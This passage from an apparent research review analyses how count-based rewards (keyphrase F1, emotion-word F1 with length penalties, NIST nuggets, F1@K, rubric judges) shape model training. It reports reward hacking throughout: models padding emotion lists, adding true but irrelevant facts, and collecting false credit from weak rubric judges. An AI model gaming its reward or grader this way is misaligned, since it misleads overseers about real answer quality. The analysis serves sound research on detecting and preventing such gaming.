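Suppose an abstract has four present keyphrases and the model has named two of them correctly, for a reward of 0.50. A wrong third phrase leaves the reward at 0.50, whereas it would lower F1 from 0.67 to 0.57. A wrong fourth phrase also leaves it at 0.50, because recall and F1 are equal when the two lists have the same length. A wrong fifth phrase lowers it to 0.44. Recall is below F1 for shorter lists and above it for longer ones, so the reward is always the smaller of the two. The model can therefore make $R$ guesses without risking a lower reward, and after that a guess has to be likely enough to be correct that it raises expected F1. But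 the model isn't given $R$, so it has to estimate from the abstract how many phrases it can list before a wrong one lowers the reward.

Chan and colleagues trained their models on about 510,000 papers from the KP20k collection and tested them on five collections. The table gives F1 for their simplest model before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over three runs.

| Test collection | Present, before | Present, after | Absent, before | Absent, after |
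|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspec | 0.262 | 0.300 | 0.008 | 0.017 |
| Krapivin | 0.354 | 0.362 | 0.036 | 0.046 |
| NUS | 0.397 | 0.426 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| SemEval | 0.283 | 0.327 | 0.028 | 0.027 |
| KP20k | 0.367 | 0.383 | 0.032 | 0.047 |

The switch from recall to F1 explains only part of these gains. On KP20k, training with plain F1 as the reward gave 0.378 for present phrases and 0.042 for absent ones, not far below the adaptive version. The difference was larger on F1@5, a variant that grades the first five phrases and pads shorter lists with wrong answers. On present phrases, the adaptive reward gave an F1@5 of 0.310, compared with 0.278 for plain F1 and 0.291 for the model before reinforcement learning. Since short lists score lower on F1@5, the switch probably helped mainly by keeping lists from getting too short.

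Computing separate rewards for present and absent phrases, as Chan and colleagues do, mattered more. When they used a single reward for the whole list, F1 for absent phrases fell to 0.006, well below its level before reinforcement learning. They explain that a correct phrase of either kind raised the reward equally, so the model concentrated on the present phrases, which are easier. The incentive to collect easy points existed here even though no judge could have been fooled and every credited phrase was on the reference list.

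The reward also needs a rule for duplicates. Chan and colleagues delete repeated phrases before they compute evaluation scores, but they don't specify whether they also do so before computing the reward. Deleting repeats prevents a model from gaining reward by writing the phrase it is most confident in twice, but it also prevents repeats from lowering precision, so the model has no incentive to avoid them.

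### Charging for repetition and for the wrong quantity

Exact matching gives no credit for near misses. If the reference is "natural language processing", then "natural language generation" scores zero, just as "apple tree" would. *Keyphrase Generation with Fine-Grained Evaluation-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) therefore gives partial credit. Each generated phrase gets a score for its closest match on the reference list, based on how many words the two share and how many words one would have to add, delete or change to make them identical. The list's score is the average over its phrases.

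Like the fraction correct, this average favours a list of one sure phrase, so Luo and colleagues multiply it by a quantity term,

$$1-\frac{(R-k)^2}{\max(R,k)^2}.$$

With four reference phrases, the multiplier is 0.94 for three phrases, 0.96 for five, and 0.75 for either two or eight. Unlike most penalties on length, it also punishes lists that are too short. When Luo and colleagues removed it, the model wrote fewer phrases and F1@5 for present phrases on KP20k fell from 0.330 to 0.320. (Their main results give 0.327 for the same full method, so the real drop may be smaller.)

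Partial credit creates a second problem because fragments of a correct phrase can each earn something. The repetition term goes through the phrases from the highest score to the lowest and counts their words. Any phrase that takes a word over the number of times it occurs in the reference list gets zero. Without this term, the model wrote "natural processing", "natural language" and even "natural natural natural" when the reference was "natural language processing". With it, only one of these could earn credit, since the reference contains "natural" once. Removing the term lowered F1 only from 0.391 to 0.390 and raised the score for individual words from 0.494 to 0.497. Luo and colleagues give no error bars for these figures, so the examples are better evidence for the term than the scores are.

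The first stage of training uses this fine-grained reward, and the second uses an F1 reward, following Chan and colleagues. The model trained in both stages reached an F1 of 0.391 for present phrases on KP20k, compared with 0.386 for the best of the earlier models.

Other researchers changed the form of the output instead of the reward. Xie, Song and colleagues (2023) surveyed 167 works on keyphrase prediction and tested representative models on the same data. One2Set, which treats keyphrases as a set instead of an ordered sequence, was the best of three ways to generate them. It still did worse than extraction models at predicting keyphrases that appear in the text.

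### Emotion words that cost nothing

In open-vocabulary emotion recognition, a model takes a short video and names the person's emotions without a fixed list of labels. *AffectGPT-R1* (Lian, 2025) used the task's evaluation metric as a reward, and *AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) continued the work. Both papers use GRPO, with four answers per group, on 1,000 human-labeled clips.

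The metric has to treat words like "joyful" and "happy" as near-synonyms. It first reduces different forms of a word to one, so "happiness" becomes "happy", and then replaces synonyms with a single word. Next it maps each word to a basic emotion using an emotion wheel, a chart that arranges specific emotions under a few basic ones. Finally it deletes duplicates and computes F1 on the groups that remain. The reward is the average F1 over five wheels.

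Suppose the reference is "angry" and "worried". The answer "angry, furious, irritated, worried, anxious, nervous" gets the same score as "angry, worried", provided all six words fall into the same two groups. Extra words may also raise the score, because the wheels group emotions differently and a second word could match on a wheel where the first one missed. A word from a wrong group still lowers precision, so this isn't a pure count reward, but the penalty is applied per wrong group, not per word.

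After training with this reward, the model wrote long lists full of redundant emotion words. Lian and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the lists take longer to generate and are harder to read. They tried three penalties, each of which multiplies the reward when the list has more words than the reference:

$$P_1=\frac{1}{k-R+1},\qquad P_2=\frac{R}{k},\qquad P_3=\frac{\log R}{\log k}\qquad (k>R).$$

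For $k\le R$, all three equal 1. With four reference emotions, a list of eight keeps 20%, 50% or 67% of its reward:

| Words named (reference has 4) | $P_1$, strict | $P_2$, medium | $P_3$, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

The order from strict to loose does not hold for very short references. If the reference has one emotion, $\log R$ is zero, so the "loose" penalty as written removes all the reward from any answer with two or more words. A two-word answer keeps half its reward under the other two penalties.

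All three penalties can also punish a correct addition. Suppose the four reference emotions fall into four groups, and the model has named four words, three of them right and one from a wrong group. F1 is 0.75. A fifth word that supplies the missing emotion raises F1 to 0.89, but the penalized reward is 0.44 with $P_1$, 0.71 with $P_2$ and 0.77 with $P_3$. Under $P_1$ and $P_2$, then, the reward falls even when the added word is certain to be right.

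The results on 532 test clips were as follows. Lian and colleagues repeated the runs with penalties three times.

| Penalty | Score, single run | Mean of three runs | Overlong lists? | Reward degradation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_1$, strict | 67.60 | 67.74 ± 0.15 | no | yes |
| $P_2$, medium | 67.79 | 68.05 ± 0.33 | no | no |
| $P_3$, loose | 68.05 | 68.00 ± 0.10 | no | no |
| None | 68.39 | not reported | yes | no |

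Lian's paper gives 67.44 for the strict penalty, and the same single-run scores for the others. Lian and colleagues recommend the medium and loose penalties. They don't define "reward degradation", but it presumably means the reward fell during training.

All three penalties apparently stopped the long lists and lowered the score by less than one point. The papers report length only as overlong or not, without the average number of words, so it is hard to say more about it. The ranking of the penalties is also uncertain, because the medium penalty scores lower than the loose one in the single runs but slightly higher in the repeated ones, and the run without a penalty has no repeats.

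The ablation also suggests that padding accounts for little of the improvement. Reinforcement learning without a penalty raised the score by 5.87 points, from 62.52 to 68.39, and adding the loose penalty lowered the score by only 0.34 points. The extra words may have accumulated largely because the reward did not penalize them, although Lian and colleagues attribute the long lists to the better chance of a match.

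In a separate experiment, in which the model also wrote out its reasoning, Lian varied the number of components in the reward instead of the number of words in the answer. Training with a reward for accuracy and correct format gave a score of 66.49. The score fell to 65.38 with an added component for agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and to 64.66 with another for emotion words in the reasoning that matched the reference. With a fifth component, in which another model rated how well the reasoning fitted the video, it dropped to 59.53, below the model's score of 62.52 before reinforcement learning. Lian attributes the decline to interference between the components, but the fifth may have been a poor signal on its own, since training on it alone gave 59.93.

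### Learning a length or learning to judge

Each of these rewards compares the length of the model's list with the length of the reference list. They are meant to teach the model how many items to list for each input. But if nearly all reference lists have about four items, a model that always stops at four avoids the penalty just as well as one that chooses the length based on the input.

The keyphrase results suggest that much of the learning was of the first kind. After training with the adaptive reward, the simplest model of Chan and colleagues wrote 5.31 phrases per paper on KP20k, almost exactly the reference average of 5.27. But it wrote about 0.9 too many present phrases and 0.9 too few absent ones. For a typical paper, the number of present phrases was off by 2.1, compared with 2.3 before training, which is a large error when the average paper has fewer than three present phrases.

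Luo and colleagues found something similar. After the first stage of their training, the model wrote 3.2 present phrases on average, compared with 3.3 in the reference lists, while a model trained on F1 alone wrote 3.8. They consider the lower number more reasonable. But the model's F1 on KP20k was 0.365, no better than the 0.367 that one of the underlying models scored without reinforcement learning. The model had learned to produce roughly the right number of phrases, with wording closer to the references, but it didn't get more phrases exactly right.

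With the adaptive reward, F1 for present phrases rose from 0.367 to 0.383 while their number hardly changed (3.78 before and 3.73 after), so the model must also have gotten better at choosing phrases. That improvement presumably comes from the reward for matches, not from the part of the reward that depends on length.

For emotions, the best test is a task that needs a different length of answer, such as sentiment analysis, where the answer is simply positive or negative. With sound, video and text as input, Lian and colleagues' model scored 0.2 to 1.9 points lower on all four sentiment datasets after reinforcement learning than before it. They attribute this partly to the model naming many nuanced emotions where one simple label would do. This appears to be the model trained with the loose penalty, since both score 68.05 on the main test, so a penalty that stopped overlong lists on one task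 didn't stop excess words on another. Length can't fully explain the drop, however. Lian and colleagues also attribute it to the difference between the tasks, and the same model improved on datasets with a single basic emotion per clip, in one case from 78.80 to 93.75.

A more direct test would compare a model's error in the number of items it writes for each input with the error from always writing the average number. If the two were about equal, the model would have learned little from the penalty except the average. A fixed penalty per item avoids this shortcut because whether an item is worth including depends on how likely it is to be right, but developers have to choose the size of the penalty.

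The length of a reference list depends partly on how people made it. For the emotion clips used in training, four experts chose labels in two rounds, and a label stayed only if at least two of them chose it in the second. Requiring three would have produced shorter references, so the same answer could have counted as too long. Keyphrase references also leave out acceptable answers. Chan and colleagues used Wikipedia and acronyms to find other names for the reference phrases, such as "principal component analysis" for "pca", and found at least one for 14.1% of the phrases. Accepting these names raised their simplest trained model's F1 for present phrases from 0.383 to 0.396.

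A medical answer or a machine-written rubric usually has no reference count, so the developer has to choose a value for $R$ in these formulas. Setting it to ten would reward the model for writing about ten items, regardless of how many the question needs.

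## Scoring rules and training experiments that count correct facts

The keyphrase and emotion rewards compare a model's list with a finished reference list. A reference list for "Who is Christopher Reeve?" is much harder to write, because the number of true statements about him has no natural limit. A grader can check each statement in an answer but can't easily tell how many the answer should have contained, so recall has no obvious denominator.

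### Essential facts and a length allowance

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) faced this problem in the early 2000s, when it began testing systems that answered "Who is" and "What is" questions from news articles. In *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, Voorhees describes a pilot with 25 questions and eight systems. For each question, an assessor listed facts about the subject, called nuggets, and marked as vital those that a good definition had to include. Recall was the share of vital nuggets that an answer contained.

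Recall alone wouldn't work, since a system could get a perfect score by returning the entire document collection. Precision was harder to define because assessors couldn't count all the facts in an answer. Voorhees asks how many there are in "stars on Sunday in ABC's remake of 'Rear Window'". NIST therefore based precision on length. An answer was allowed 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each nugget it contained, vital or not. Precision was 1 if the answer stayed within its allowance, and otherwise the allowance divided by the answer's length.

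A nugget that wasn't vital therefore earned no recall but made room for itself. Each nugget counted only once, so repeating one used up space without adding to the allowance. The final score was a weighted version of F1:

$$F_\beta=\frac{(\beta^2+1)\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\beta^2\times\text{precision}+\text{recall}}.$$

With $\beta=1$ this is ordinary F1, and a higher $\beta$ gives more weight to recall. The pilot used $\beta=5$. Voorhees calls the value arbitrary, but says it reflects how important content is and how crudely length measures precision.

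For Christopher Reeve, the assessor listed six nuggets, three of them vital: his acting career, his accident, and his treatment. One system returned five fragments totaling about 170 characters. They covered the first two vital nuggets, which made recall 2/3, and one that wasn't vital, his activism on spinal cord injuries. The response was under the 300-character allowance, so precision was 1.

Suppose another system also finds the treatment, but only by copying sentences until its answer is thousands of characters long. It now has four nuggets and an allowance of 400 characters.

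| Answer | Recall | Precision | Score, $\beta=5$ | Score, $\beta=3$ | Score, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 170 characters | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.69 | **0.80** |
| With treatment, 2,000 characters | 1.00 | 0.20 | **0.87** | **0.71** | 0.33 |
| With treatment, 4,000 characters | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.18 |

With $\beta=5$, the extra vital fact is worth including as long as the answer grows to no more than 5,400 characters, about thirty times its original length. The limit is 2,200 characters with $\beta=3$ and 600 with $\beta=1$.

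The pilot's results also depended on $\beta$. With $\beta=5$, the two best systems wrote 936 and 1,121 characters on average. When Voorhees lowered $\beta$, a system that averaged 165 characters moved into first place, and the wordiest dropped from sixth to last. However, the assessors had also rated the answers as a whole, before anyone counted nuggets. They preferred the two systems that led with $\beta=5$ and liked the two tersest least, so there was some reason to favour recall.

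NIST then used the method in the 2003 round of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation series it runs. In *TREC2003 QA at BBN*, Xu, Licuanan and Weischedel describe a deliberately simple baseline they submitted. Their program went through the retrieved documents in order and copied each sentence that mentioned the subject, unless more than 70% of the sentence's words had already appeared. It stopped once the answer passed 4,000 characters. They set the limit that high because the score favoured recall.

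The baseline scored 0.49, and the only systems in the evaluation that scored higher were their own three, at 0.520 to 0.555. They suggest that the field was immature or that long answers "fooled" the score, and both may be true. They also calculated that perfect precision would have raised their best score from 0.555 to only 0.614, while perfect recall would have raised it to 0.797. Teams therefore had little reason to shorten their answers.

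The lead over the baseline may have been due to chance. Voorhees's *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track* reports that, on a test of 50 questions, two scores had to differ by 0.1 to give 95% confidence in their ranking. The same overview uses $\beta=3$ instead of 5. It doesn't explain the change and describes the method as the same as in 2003, but the success of the sentence-copying baseline is a plausible reason. In the Reeve example, this change is enough to put the short answer ahead of the 4,000-character one.

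Changing the weight didn't settle which facts should count as vital. In *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees and Dang report that answers written by a person at the University of Maryland scored only 0.299, compared with 0.248 for the best automatic system. They suggest that people disagree about which facts are interesting, though some of the person's answers also lost points for including information that the rules excluded.

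### A recall that stops at K facts

Newer evaluators get around the problem of counting facts by using a language model to split an answer into separate claims. They then look for evidence, often through a web search, and have a model decide whether it supports each claim. This gives a usable measure of precision, but recall still needs a denominator. SAFE, an evaluator from Google DeepMind's 2024 work on long factual answers, uses a fixed number $K$. *VERISCORE* (2024) adopted the same score, called F1@K. If an answer contains $n$ claims and evidence supports $S$ of them, then

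$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{n},\qquad \text{recall}=\min\left(\frac{S}{K},\,1\right),$$

and F1@K is their harmonic mean. Recall rises with each supported claim until there are $K$ of them, and then stays at 1.

Suppose a short answer makes ten claims, all correct and relevant. One padded version adds 30 true but irrelevant claims, and another adds the same 30 plus ten false ones.

| Answer | Supported claims | All claims | F1@10 | F1@40 |
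|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and accurate | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Padded with true claims | 40 | 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Padded with true and false claims | 40 | 50 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

With $K=10$, the short answer ties with the first padded version and beats the second, but with $K=40$ it scores far below both. The formula has no term for relevance or repetition, so an evaluator has to remove irrelevant and repeated facts before counting. If it extracts the same fact twice in different words, $S$ rises by two.

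The limit on recall also doesn't remove the incentive to pad. Suppose an answer contains ten true claims and five false ones, and $K=10$. Recall is already 1, precision is 0.67 and F1@K is 0.80. Adding 30 trivial true claims raises precision to 0.89 and F1@K to 0.94, because the same five errors are now a smaller share of the answer.

*VERISCORE* sets $K$ separately for each domain, to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it tests. If those models all start writing longer answers, $K$ goes up and the same short answer to the same question gets a lower score.

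In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) criticise $K$ as a "semi-arbitrary constant" that doesn't reflect how many facts an answer should contain. They report the number of supported claims instead. They also object that recall can exceed 1, but the formula in *VERISCORE* prevents this.

F1@K remains in use despite this criticism. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests with $K=32$ and $K=64$. On Factory, a set of hard questions, the untrained model has a recall of 0.239 at $K=64$, or about 15 supported claims per answer. Each additional supported claim in an answer that far below the limit of 64 raises recall, just as it would raise a plain count.

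*Beyond Precision* (2026) instead returns to something like NIST's nuggets. It extracts a list of reference facts from documents retrieved for the question and measures how well the answer covers them, taking their importance into account. A true claim about another subject therefore doesn't increase recall. But the quality of the list depends on the documents retrieved, and NIST's experience suggests that people will disagree about which facts are important.

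### Rewarding precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues, most of them at Meta, used claim counts as a training reward and describe two ways a model can exploit them. It can give fewer facts, since an answer with one correct fact has the same perfect precision as an answer with fifty and is much easier to write. It can also pad its answer with correct facts that don't address the question. When they asked a model in an early experiment who Leon Wildes was, it replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work weren't readily available, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. In the extreme case, a model could answer every question with the same Wikipedia article and score well on both precision and detail.

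Their reward therefore has three parts:

$$r=\underbrace{\frac{S}{n+1}}_{\text{precision}}+\underbrace{\lambda\log(1+S)}_{\text{detail}}+\underbrace{\mu\,b}_{\text{relevance}}$$

Here $b$ is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1 instead. Because of the logarithm, each additional correct fact adds less than the one before. With $\lambda=0.1$ and a natural logarithm, the first five correct facts add 0.18 to the reward, while going from 30 to 35 adds only 0.015.

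Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. They used a larger model to write 7,000 factual questions that resembled real users' requests. For 3,000 of these questions, they sampled ten answers each and trained the small model to imitate the one with the highest precision. They used the other 4,000 for reinforcement learning with Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation, and sampled four answers per question.

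Checking an answer with the original VeriScore software took about two minutes, too slow for training that computes the reward thousands of times. Extracting and checking claims in parallel reduced this to less than five seconds. The relevance judge was the original 8B model, which first wrote its own answer and then compared it with the answer being scored. The final tests used the original VeriScore and a different judge, GPT-4o, which reduces the risk of mistaking one grader's quirks for an improvement.

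The results below are averages over six sets of questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Parts of the reward | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
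| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The model trained on precision and detail has the highest precision in the table and the lowest win rate. Chen and colleagues found that its answers contained more general statements that were correct but less relevant to the question. Such statements raise the number of supported claims, and they can raise precision too because they are unlikely to be wrong. Here training exploited the weakness of F1@K described above. Judges' bias towards long answers can't explain the low win rate, since it would have helped this model.

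The table gives less support to the worry that models will say too little. Training on precision alone increased the number of supported claims from 23.5 to 30.0. The earlier imitation stage had reduced it to 17.5, probably because the most precise of ten answers tends to be a short one. The extra 1 in the denominator of the precision term may have prevented a similar decline under GRPO. Chen and colleagues added it to avoid dividing by zero, but it also means that one correct fact scores only 0.50, ten score 0.91 and fifty score 0.98.

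Adding the relevance term to precision raised the win rate to 54.4% and lowered precision by 1.6 points. With a small weight on detail as well ($\lambda=0.01$), the model made about four more supported claims per answer and the win rate was 51.8%. Raising that weight to 0.1 brought back the padding, along with more false or unverifiable claims. One likely reason is that the higher weight made detail count for more relative to relevance. Winning the comparison adds 0.1 to the reward, while doubling the number of correct facts adds at most 0.007 at $\lambda=0.01$ and up to 0.069 at $\lambda=0.1$.

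Chen and colleagues chose the version with $\lambda=0$ as their main model, so the 23% increase in detail that they report came from a reward without a detail term. The ablation most clearly supports the relevance term. A comparison with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), an older training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, also supports it. DPO reached nearly the same precision (67.8%), but its win rate was only 37.8%. For each question, Chen and colleagues had trained it on two answers of similar length that differed as much as possible in precision, chosen without considering relevance.

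The study has no human ratings, and Chen and colleagues give no error bars, so small differences such as 54.4% against 51.8% may not mean much. The main model's win rate also varied from 65.2% on one question set to 47.1% on another.

### A checklist from the model's own answers

Li and colleagues at Baidu tried to supply the missing denominator by building a checklist for each question. They sampled eight answers from the untrained model, split them into claims and checked the claims against Wikipedia. They then removed duplicates and unimportant items from the supported claims. For Qwen2.5-14B, the model in their main experiments, this reduced the average number of true claims per question from 38 to 11.

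During training, a verifier compares the policy's answer with the checklist and marks each item as stated, contradicted or missing. The reward has three main parts:

- Recall is the share of checklist items that the answer states correctly.
- Checklist precision is the number of items stated correctly, divided by the number stated correctly or contradicted.
- Truthfulness is the average score that a separate model gives to all the claims in the answer, including those outside the checklist. Li and colleagues trained this model on claims that Wikipedia supported or refuted.

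Smaller terms cover general quality, format and length. The length penalty starts at 850 tokens and reaches its maximum at 2,048, but it rarely mattered because the policy's responses levelled off at around 700 tokens.

Because the checklist is fixed, recall has an upper limit, and neither repeating an item nor adding a true claim that isn't on the list raises recall. But the truthfulness term is an average, so an irrelevant claim can still raise it if the scoring model rates that claim as more likely to be true than the rest of the answer.

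Li and colleagues varied the weights of the three parts. The table shows recall (at $K=32$) and precision on LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, and win rates over the untrained model on two other sets.

| Weight on recall | Weight on checklist precision | Weight on truthfulness | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | Win rate, LongFact | Win rate, Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
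| Untrained model | – | – | 0.661 | 0.435 | – | – |
| 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 0.678 | 0.424 | 95.0% | 81.5% |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.695 | 0.490 | 96.4% | 79.3% |
| 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 0.681 | 0.552 | 94.6% | 65.5% |
| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.434 | 0.679 | 49.2% | 22.9% |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.369 | 0.724 | 36.8% | 15.3% |

With truthfulness as the only factual reward, precision rose to 0.724 and recall fell to 0.369. Chen and colleagues had warned about this loss of detail, although their own ablation didn't show it. The results may differ because Li and colleagues' truthfulness term is a plain average, so an answer with one very safe claim can get nearly the maximum score. This is only a guess, because the two studies also used different models and starting points.

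Li and colleagues prefer the weights 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. On LongFact, recall rose from 0.729 to 0.776 as the weight on truthfulness went from 0 to 1/2. It dropped sharply, to 0.642, only when they removed the recall term. These results partly contradict the steady trade-off the paper describes, in which more weight on truthfulness raises precision and lowers recall.

They also tested a simpler reward, closer to a plain count, starting from another 14B model already trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model. For one version, the factual reward was its FActScore, the share of its claims that Wikipedia supports. Another version also received credit for the number of claims. The figures below are for LongFact, and the win rates are against the starting model.

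| Reward | Recall at $K=64$ | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.403 | 0.760 | – |
| Share of claims supported | 0.406 | 0.780 | 29.6% |
| Share supported plus number of claims | 0.652 | 0.757 | 70.3% |
| Checklist and truthfulness | 0.668 | 0.783 | 79.3% |

Adding the count increased recall by more than half and lowered precision by about two points. The win rate rose from 29.6% to 70.3%, most of the way to the full method's. On Factory, the version with the count had a slightly higher F1@64 than the full method, 0.247 against 0.242.

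This seems to conflict with Chen and colleagues' finding that credit for detail made answers less helpful, but the judges had different tasks. Li and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to rank answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, so the ranking partly measured what the count rewarded. Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o how well the answers followed the user's instructions, a criterion that gives more reason to penalise irrelevant facts. It also seems likely that the starting model said too little, in which case rewarding it for saying more would have improved its answers. Li and colleagues' experiment shows that a count can correct answers that are too sparse, but we can't tell from it how many of the added claims were relevant.

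The checklist can miss important facts because it contains only those that the untrained model stated in at least one of eight attempts. If the model never mentioned the most important fact about a subject, the policy gets no recall credit for learning to include it. Li and colleagues intended this limit, because they want the model to express what it knows more reliably, not to learn new facts. NIST's assessors, by contrast, could add a vital fact to the list even if no system had found it.

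### Diminishing credit compared with a cap

The logarithm in Chen and colleagues' reward and the limit in F1@K both reduce the credit for further facts, but they encourage different behaviour. Suppose a reward consists of precision plus some credit for detail, and 75% of an answer's claims are correct so far. As in the earlier example with diagnoses, we can calculate how probable the next claim must be before adding it raises the expected reward.

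| Credit for detail | Threshold after 20 claims | Threshold after 100 claims |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 per correct claim | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| 0.01 per correct claim, up to 30 claims | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| $0.1\times\log(1+S)$ | 0.67 | 0.66 |

With a fixed credit per claim, the threshold falls as the answer gets longer. One more claim barely changes the precision of a long answer but still earns the full 0.01, so the reward encourages guesses in a long answer that it wouldn't in a short one. With logarithmic credit, the credit for each additional claim shrinks at about the same rate as the claim's effect on precision. For a fairly long answer with precision $P$, the threshold is therefore approximately $P^2/(P+\lambda)$, regardless of length.

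A cap gives the same incentive as the fixed credit until the answer reaches the limit, when the threshold jumps to the answer's current precision. Under F1@K, the threshold for an answer with a precision of 0.8 similarly jumps from about 0.44 just before the $K$th supported claim to 0.80 after it. This encourages a model to make doubtful claims until it reaches the limit and then become cautious, whatever the question. If the limit is 30, an answer to a question that needs five facts still earns credit for 25 more, and an answer to a question that needs 60 earns no credit for facts beyond the first 30.

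A developer who uses logarithmic credit therefore doesn't have to decide in advance how many facts each question needs. The first few facts add the most credit, so very short answers gain the most from including more, and 60 correct facts still earn more credit than 40. The developer still has to choose $\lambda$, and the results of Chen and colleagues show how much that choice matters.

A cap has the advantage of limiting the total credit for detail, whereas a logarithm keeps growing. Neither discourages a claim that is certainly true but irrelevant to the question, because a probability close to 1 exceeds every threshold in the table. Such a claim raises precision even when the credit for detail is zero. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared a logarithm with a cap in otherwise identical training runs, so the case for the logarithm rests mainly on this arithmetic.

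## Training runs in which more criteria are met and answers get worse

As with counts of facts, a policy can raise its rubric score without improving its answers. One way is false credit, where the judge marks a criterion as met when it isn't. The other is true credit for an unhelpful addition, where the added text meets the criterion but makes the answer worse for the reader. Only unhelpful additions are a fault of counting itself, and a more accurate judge doesn't prevent them.

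The training score goes up whether the answers improve or get worse, so researchers need other judges to tell which happened. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) regraded the answers from their training runs with stronger judges, first with the same rubrics and then without any rubric.

### A weak judge and a strong one

The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using 12,519 medical prompts in some runs and 19,806 scientific prompts in others. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a large machine-written collection. In a sample of 500 medical prompts, each had about 26 criteria. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used GPT-OSS-120B, an open model that is more accurate and costs more to run. All other training settings were the same.

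The reference panel consisted of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and played no part in training. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. They took the criteria that the training judge credited now but had not credited 25 steps earlier, and defined the exploitation rate as the share of these, by weight, that all three panel models rejected. If the new credits are worth 10 points and the whole panel rejects 4 of those points, the rate is 40%. (*Rubric Dropout* tracks a similar share, but over all criteria instead of the newly credited ones.)

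| | GPT-4o-mini, medicine | GPT-4o-mini, science | GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | GPT-OSS-120B, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that agree with the panel's majority | 82.9% | 75.8% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Verdicts that wrongly give credit | 10.3% | 19.8% | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Verdicts that wrongly refuse it | 6.8% | 4.4% | 3.2% | 2.4% |
| Exploitation rate during training | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

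With the weak judge, most of the new credit at the end of training was false. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same pattern in medicine, starting near 39% and rising by about 25 points, so a larger policy doesn't avoid the problem.

The rate of false credits can rise even if the policy isn't finding new ways to fool the judge. If 39 of 100 new credits are false at first, and the number of genuine ones later falls from 61 to 21 because the policy has run out of real improvements, the rate rises to 65% with no more false credits than before. Something like this probably contributed to the rise. In the medical run with the weak judge, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then slipped to 0.36 by step 450. But the training judge's score kept rising to the end or close to it, so the policy was still collecting credit that the panel didn't recognise.

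The same split appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in this training. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak judge, the policy peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

The panel is also made of language models, so Mahmoud and colleagues compared it with medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 verdicts per field. They used macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3, and the weak judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science. The strong training judge scored 80.2 and 80.1, within the panel models' range. It is therefore less clear which is right when the panel rejects a criterion that the strong judge credited, although agreement among three models from different companies should be some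 evidence for the panel's verdict.

A single accuracy figure can also hide whether a judge gives too much credit or too little. In one test, *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (2026) switched a grading system from Gemini 3 Flash to GPT-6.1-Sol and found no clear difference in F1. But the system wrongly gave credit about 92 fewer times per pass through the data and wrongly refused it 155 more times. The stricter judge seems preferable for training, since refusing a deserved point may slow learning, while giving an undeserved one reinforces a failure. The paper makes this argument but doesn't test it in a training run.

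### How judges give false credit

Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain each of 53,447 false credits in one sentence, and a smaller model sorted the explanations into three kinds. The ibuprofen case can illustrate all three kinds, using a criterion that requires the answer to warn of serious bleeding and explain that both drugs impair clotting.

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The answer gives the warning without the explanation, and the judge credits the whole criterion.
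- **Implicit content (34.6%).** The answer only tells the patient to check with a pharmacist first, and the judge infers the warning.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer mentions that ibuprofen can upset the stomach, and the judge accepts this because it is also about side effects.

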